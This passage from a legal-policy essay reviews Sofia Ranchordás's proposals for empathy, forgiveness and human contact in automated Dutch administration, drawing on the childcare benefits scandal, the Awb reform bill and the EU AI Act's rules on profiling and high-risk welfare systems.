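Ranchordás proposes reversing the burden of proof for things that an automated system has detected, so the reversal might not help parents. The risk-classification model only produced a score and did not detect missing signatures, so under a literal reading of the proposal the parent would still have to prove the claim. The proposal would help families even less if officials investigated them after a tip about their childcare provider.

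Parents who really had paid €200 too little would have been harder to help. An official might have told them by phone what was wrong, but they would still have needed forgiveness or a proportional recovery rule to keep most of the benefit.

### Objections

Critics of empathy in law fear that it makes decisions arbitrary and gives officials an excuse for favouritism. Ranchordás replies that legislation is often a reaction to an emotional case, so it is ironic to expect officials and judges to remove all emotion when they apply it. This does not answer the worry about arbitrary decisions. Her better reply is that lawmakers can build empathy into procedures, so that it depends less on an official's temperament.

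Empathy could also lead to unequal treatment. Ranchordás mentions the concern that officials may empathise only with people who resemble them, and cites a study that found that American judges with daughters voted in a more feminist way on gender issues than judges who had only sons. The childcare benefits scandal gives reason to take this concern seriously, because Dutch officials used their discretion to request data on every applicant with Ghanaian nationality. If they had also been free to forgive mistakes, they might have forgiven some groups more readily than others. Measures that apply to everyone, such as clearer forms, avoid this problem.

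Ranchordás thinks it is only partly true that empathy would widen officials' discretion. She cites a study of officials who deal directly with the public, which found that empathy affects their decisions, but that the effect depends on how citizens approach them and on the limits of their powers. Diane Ring, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, is not fully convinced and suggests that discretion is easier to control if the law lists categories of hardship in advance. Ranchordás wants authorities to judge exceptional circumstances case by case without making numerous individual exceptions, and Ring finds it unclear whether they can do both. The article gives no rule for deciding how much forgiveness is too much. France's policy of forgiving only first-time mistakes is crude, but people can predict how it will apply.

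The most important objection in the Dutch case is that a statute may leave no room for empathy. Ranchordás believes that existing principles of administrative law are flexible enough to handle many problems of automation. The Council of State's reversal in October 2019 supports this, since it required no new law. But until then, a lenient official would have contradicted the highest court's reading of the statute. Ranchordás places the duty of empathy mainly on public authorities, but in this case judges or lawmakers had to act first.

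#### Coglianese's alternative

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is much more optimistic about automation. He points out that administrative law developed largely to control the discretion of human officials, and that well-designed algorithms could reduce this discretion. Human decisions can be inconsistent. Among the fifteen most active judges in one American social security office, the share of applicants who won benefits ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent.

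This optimism applies only to responsible automation. Coglianese suggests that before an agency replaces its staff's decisions with an algorithm's, it could have the staff and the algorithm decide the same randomly selected cases and have experts examine the differences. MiDAS would almost certainly have failed such a test.

Ranchordás cites Coglianese, who also fears that an automated state would lack empathy but would rather give people a "right to human empathy" than a right to a human decision. The algorithm would decide, and officials with less paperwork would have more time to listen and help. This could work well when the decision is correct and the person mainly needs an explanation. It would do little for the parent with the missing signature unless the official who listened could also change the outcome. Ranchordás's proposal is better on this point because authorities would have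 to reconsider the decision in light of what they learned.

### What Dutch law had adopted by late 2026

The main Dutch reform is a bill to strengthen the safeguards in the General Administrative Law Act (Awb), which governs how authorities make decisions and how citizens can object to them. The bill resembles Ranchordás's proposals in several ways, but the political pressure for it came from elsewhere. In a debate published on 1848.nl, a member of parliament recalled that the parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy had recommended reforming the Awb and providing more personal contact, and complained that the bill was years overdue.

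The government put a first version of the bill out for public consultation in 2024, and sixty assessments of its practical effects followed. Public bodies broadly supported its aims but estimated that it would cost at least €300 million a year. The government has set aside €10 million a year from 2030, according to Gemeente.nu's *Stand van zaken wetsvoorstel Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb* (2026). In June, interior minister Heerma told parliament in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) that the government would revise important parts of the bill and phase it in.

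By September the government had settled on a smaller bill. As Gemeente.nu reports, it wants to proceed with the less demanding parts. Public bodies had mostly considered it feasible to excuse missed deadlines more often, give fuller reasons for decisions and write existing case law on proportionality into the act. The government is also trying to keep two more ambitious elements:

- **Proportionality:** A broader test would serve as a safety valve when a decision hits a person or business exceptionally hard. This comes closest to Ranchordás's duty to forgive, and could have helped parents who had paid slightly too little.
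- **Personal contact:** Authorities could contact people who object to a decision and try to solve the problem early. The first version made this contact compulsory, but the revised one lets authorities decide when it would be useful.

The government has dropped three other parts for now: correcting obvious errors, hearing people more often about financial decisions, and showing them the relevant documents before they object. These are serious losses from Ranchordás's point of view, because a parent who could see the file before objecting might have spotted the missing signature, and a right to correct obvious errors might have let them add it. The government is still looking for a long-term way to introduce a broader right to make mistakes.

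In October, Parliament was still waiting for the final text, and its members asked when they would receive the additional assessments and the decision on the bill's content (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden over stand van zaken wetsvoorstel Wet versterking*, 2026).

A right to make a mistake has advanced further in a separate bill on enforcing social security rules. The lower house passed it on 2 July 2026, according to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), which must also approve it. Janos (2026) explains on the blog Sargasso that the bill would let municipalities take more account of how serious a violation was, how far the person was to blame and whether the municipality had helped to cause it. The bill is meant to stop a single error from pushing someone into a spiral of debt. It covers social security, such as the assistance that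 municipalities pay, but not the childcare benefit, which the tax authorities administer under a different law.

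## From individual mistakes to risk categories: Ranchordás's work from 2023 to 2026

The Duke article was about citizens who had made a mistake and needed an authority to forgive it. Ranchordás then turned to an earlier stage, when an authority decides whom to suspect. In *The invisible citizen in the digital state*, Ranchordás (2024) argues that digital government has made citizens and administrative law invisible to each other. Citizens no longer meet an official at a counter who can tell them what they are entitled to. Authorities look at data about a person and lose sight of the person, who has rights and sometimes makes mistakes.

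### Three shifts in administrative law

In the chapter, Ranchordás counts it as a gain that computers reduce inconsistencies and errors where a rule leaves little to judge, such as whether an income is below a limit. But she sees a danger when an authority has to interpret somebody's circumstances and the software turns that judgment into fixed categories.

Administrative law is also becoming a system for managing data and assessing risk. Lawyers ask how an authority collected, shared and processed its data, and officials increasingly check assessments that a computer has prepared.

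The third change is from responding to people to predicting what they will do. An authority uses historical data to estimate who is likely to commit fraud and watches those people more closely, instead of waiting for a request or for evidence that someone has broken a rule.

This describes how the tax authorities selected some parents, but not what happened to them afterwards. The debts came from the all-or-nothing rule, which officials applied to documents about past payments, without any prediction. Ranchordás also writes that people triggered the algorithms by deviating from a model citizen, for example someone employed, on a middle income and without an immigrant background. This is too simple, because the risk-classification model combined several dozen indicators. Employment is also an odd example, because parents have to work or study to get the benefit.

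### Two parents with the same error

Suppose two parents each report 100 hours of childcare for a month in which their children attended for 96 (all figures in this example are invented). The model gives the first parent a risk score of 0.76 and the second 0.84, and officials check everything above 0.8. The second parent's score is higher only because they do not have Dutch nationality, which adds 0.08. An official holds back the second parent's payment, asks for documents and finds the error, while nobody contacts the first parent.

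Ranchordás objects to the authority basing its treatment of an individual on a group's past behaviour, because that individual may act differently from the rest of the group. The second parent could not have avoided the check by being as careful as the first.

Selection can also distort the data from which an authority learns. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 parents, and 10 percent of the applications in each contain errors. If officials check 200 parents in the first group and 50 in the second, they will find about 20 errors in the first and 5 in the second. If the authority compares only these totals, it will conclude that the first group is four times as risky and check it even more. Random checks would show that both groups have the same error rate. Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits agency, now describes random samples as the foundation of its supervision.

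The argument against profiling is harder to make when groups really do differ. If 12 percent of one group and 8 percent of another make errors, officials find 50 percent more errors per check in the first group than in the second. A defender of profiling can add that a check is not a punishment. But 88 of every 100 people checked in the first group have done nothing wrong, and whether it is fair to select them depends largely on how much the check burdens them. A suspended payment and the risk of a €9,000 debt are a much larger burden than a short phone call, so group-based selection was especially hard to defend while the all-or-nothing rule applied.

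Ranchordás suggests that models of this kind may violate the European Convention on Human Rights, citing an article from 2003. In the more recent SyRI judgment, the court was more cautious, holding that using risk profiles does not in itself violate the right to private life.

### Why officials became gatekeepers

In principle, the official who checks the second parent's application could put things right. Ranchordás writes that in the childcare case these humans in the loop had become mere gatekeepers. They lacked the instructions and resources to deal with parents properly, or had orders to follow strict policy. More generally, Ranchordás points to automation bias, poor training and human involvement that comes late, if at all. An official with little time will tend to confirm what the system has prepared.

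Ranchordás rejects the conclusion that officials should make more exceptions, because a large number of individual exceptions would conflict with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law. The chapter's examples include longer deadlines and changes to the burden of proof, both of which the Duke article had recommended for exceptional circumstances. Her emphasis has changed noticeably, although she had not wanted numerous exceptions then either. Barkhuysen and den Ouden (2025), in *Kroniek van het algemeen bestuursrecht*, similarly welcome the growing attention to what authorities and courts can realistically handle when politicians and scholars call for tailor-made decisions.

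The childcare case supports the warning, because a proportional recovery rule would have protected every family with a small shortfall without requiring anyone to plead special circumstances.

### What the chapter proposes

Ranchordás wants governments to assess how digital systems affect human rights and public values, possibly as a legal obligation. The assessments should also cover people who cannot use a system because of illness or limited skills. Citizens and officials should be able to contest automated results, and authorities should check these results against other software or a separate investigation. This check helps only if the second source is independent, because two programs that use the same wrong address will produce the same error.

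Ranchordás's most distinctive proposal is a right to human contact, which she presents as a first appeal for later work to develop. Contact would have to be diligent, thorough and meaningful, though not every interaction would have to be personal. In *Building Empathy Into an Automated State* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese warns that human decisions are not necessarily empathic. Neither thinks it is enough for a human to sign off on a decision. The chapter leaves open when the right applies, whether the official must be able to change the decision, and what a court can do if nobody answers the phone, all of which a parent would need to know to rely on the right.

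Ranchordás also argues that meaningful intervention should start when governments decide on their enforcement budgets. This proposal gets only one sentence in the chapter, but it may be the one that best fits the Dutch evidence. The benefits department was under pressure to earn back the cost of its checks, and a kinder official at the end of the process could not have removed that pressure.

### Vulnerability and administrative blindness

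The right to human contact builds on the idea of "administrative vulnerability". Ranchordás (2020) used this term in *Administrative Vulnerability and Digital Technology* for the position of people who cannot fully use their rights against public authorities or take part in public life as equals. She regards it as a form of inequality that can affect anyone.

In *Empathy as a Public Value* (2024), Ranchordás and Malou Beck, a doctoral researcher at Tilburg, distinguish two groups of people. Some cannot access a digital service or complete its forms. Others can, but automated decisions or enforcement infringe their rights, for instance because the data are biased or nobody can explain the result. A parent could be very good with computers and still be harmed by a model that treated nationality as a risk.

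The concept of vulnerability is deliberately broad. In *Kwetsbaarheid in het bestuursrecht*, Ranchordás, Spijkstra and Wolswinkel (2024) apply it both to a low-income benefit claimant and to a wealthy, highly educated parent who needs suitable schooling for a child with behavioural problems. This avoids labelling whole groups as weak but gives an authority little help in deciding whom to assist first. Beck and Ranchordás acknowledge that a universal notion of vulnerability is hard to put into practice. In the childcare case, the risks were far from equal, since poorer families faced higher debts.

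Ranchordás gave an inaugural lecture at Tilburg on 26 April 2024 about administrative blindness, meaning rules and policies that overlook everyone who does not fit the assumed average citizen. Tilburg University's *Digital government is blind to millions of 'non-average' citizens* (2024) describes this citizen as a middle-aged man with a secure job and family life and average income, schooling and digital skills. Ranchordás traces the image to stereotypes from the 1950s. She argues that rules put people in a vulnerable position by assuming that they can manage alone, and that nobody is inherently vulnerable. For example, someone who reads poorly is in much more trouble if the only warning is a letter in legal language than if an official calls.

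Blindness is an awkward metaphor for the childcare case because officials looked very closely at some people, such as every applicant with Ghanaian nationality. The chapter has a better image of citizens who are in the spotlight as risks but become invisible when their rights need protection.

In the lecture, Ranchordás called for social and legal research into who citizens actually are, including how regulation relates to gender. She also proposed that authorities make help available to everyone by default, for example in a "citizen shop" where anyone can walk in. People would then not have to prove that they are exceptional before they get help, which fits the chapter's warning against exceptions. This would cost money, and the Awb reform is already short of money.

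The third proposal was to use AI and virtual reality to help officials understand lives unlike their own. The Duke article had warned against machines that imitate empathy. The two positions are compatible, since a chatbot that imitates sympathy replaces the official, while a simulation could improve the official's understanding. But a simulation contains its designers' idea of a single mother or a recent immigrant, so it could teach officials a new stereotype. Beck and Ranchordás describe a simpler method from Bangladesh, where senior officials act as mystery shoppers at services outside their own field and go through the actual procedure without their usual privileges.

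Beck and Ranchordás write that empathy mainly concerns how people experience their dealings with government and need not change the decision. This is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere in the paper that empathy is crucial for equitable outcomes. They suggest, for instance, that a research funder could tell rejected applicants that it appreciates their effort. A polite letter would have done little for a family with a €9,000 debt, and the duty to forgive in the Duke article offered such a family more.

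### Fraud prediction under the EU's AI Act

In a footnote to the chapter, Ranchordás quotes the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. It would have banned law enforcement authorities from using AI to predict criminal or administrative offences, explicitly including fraud, from profiles. This was Parliament's negotiating position, and negotiators later dropped the broad ban. Even that version would have protected benefit claimants less than it seems to, because an agency that checks benefit applications is not normally a law enforcement authority.

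The final Act bans AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a criminal offence. The ban does not extend to administrative violations, and the word "solely" leaves room for predictions that also rest on facts about the person's own conduct.

The ban on social scoring is closer to the Dutch case. It prohibits scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if this leads to disproportionate treatment, or to harmful treatment in an unrelated context. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from irrelevant facts, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. The Commission accepts that agencies may use relevant data to estimate this risk. The Dutch tax authorities could have argued that nationality was relevant to lawful residence,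 so this ban might not have stopped their model. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

Other welfare systems may fall into the Act's high-risk category, which permits them under conditions. The category includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model that only selects applications for a manual check is a borderline case. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but never those that profile people, so the tax authorities would have struggled to use that exemption.

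Public bodies that use a high-risk system for benefits must do the following:

- Before the first use, they must assess the risks to fundamental rights, including who could suffer harm and what they will do if it occurs.
- They must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The system's design must allow these people to understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias.
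- They must register their use of the system in an EU database, keep its logs and tell people that they are using it in decisions about them.
- If a decision significantly affects someone, they must explain the system's role on request.

An official who saw only a score could hardly have exercised this kind of oversight. But the Act would not have affected the recovery rule. It might not have covered SyRI either if SyRI was a simple decision tree, as the State maintained, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Ranchordás notes in the chapter that public bodies mostly prefer such rule-based systems to complex machine learning.

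The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Public authorities have until August 2030 to adapt systems they already use.

In an interim report of 7 May 2026, a subcommittee of the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, a Dutch advisory body, called on the government to end its current data-driven profiling, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026). This would address the objection to group-based prediction more fully than Ranchordás's own proposals, since an impact assessment could still allow an authority to select people by group.

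### The 2024 parliamentary inquiry

Ranchordás's later work treats the scandal as a failure of the whole administrative system, including its policies, officials, software and courts. The parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reached a similar conclusion in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), published on 26 February 2024. It held the legislature, the government and the courts responsible, and warned that the same thing could happen again. An essay on Nederland Rechtsstaat, a website about the Dutch constitutional state, likewise argues that the discriminatory algorithm alone does not explain the injustice.

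The inquiry also examined social security, which helps test how much of the explanation depends on technology. From January 2013, a separate law in principle required agencies to fine claimants the full amount they had wrongly received, on top of the repayment, even if they had not meant to deceive anyone. Parliament had written this severity into the law itself. This supports Ranchordás's description of a punitive system, but it also shows that such a system could do serious harm without a risk model.

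In November 2014 the highest court in social security cases ruled that the fines had to reflect how far a claimant was to blame. The Council of State took almost five years longer to abandon the all-or-nothing rule for childcare benefit. Ranchordás writes in the chapter that the judiciary was unable to respond in time, which is too kind to judges who had upheld that rule. Even if the whole system was at fault, the Council of State could have prevented much of the financial damage by itself.

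### Research since 2025

Ranchordás does not appear to have publicly revised this explanation in 2025 or 2026. Lund University lists Ranchordás as a researcher on *The AI Welfare State*, which runs from September 2025 to August 2030. It also lists Ranchordás as chair of a webinar on vulnerability in the automated state on 9 December 2025. Ranchordás's own project on administrative vulnerability, with teams at Tilburg and Lund, continues until 2028.

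Tilburg University's project page, *Vulnerability in the Digital Administrative State*, attributes the childcare benefits scandal partly to parents' difficulties with digital bureaucracy and the lack of human help. The researchers plan to work with organisations that support people in vulnerable situations, which could provide better evidence of how often parents got into trouble because of digital obstacles rather than the recovery rule or suspicion about a childcare provider.
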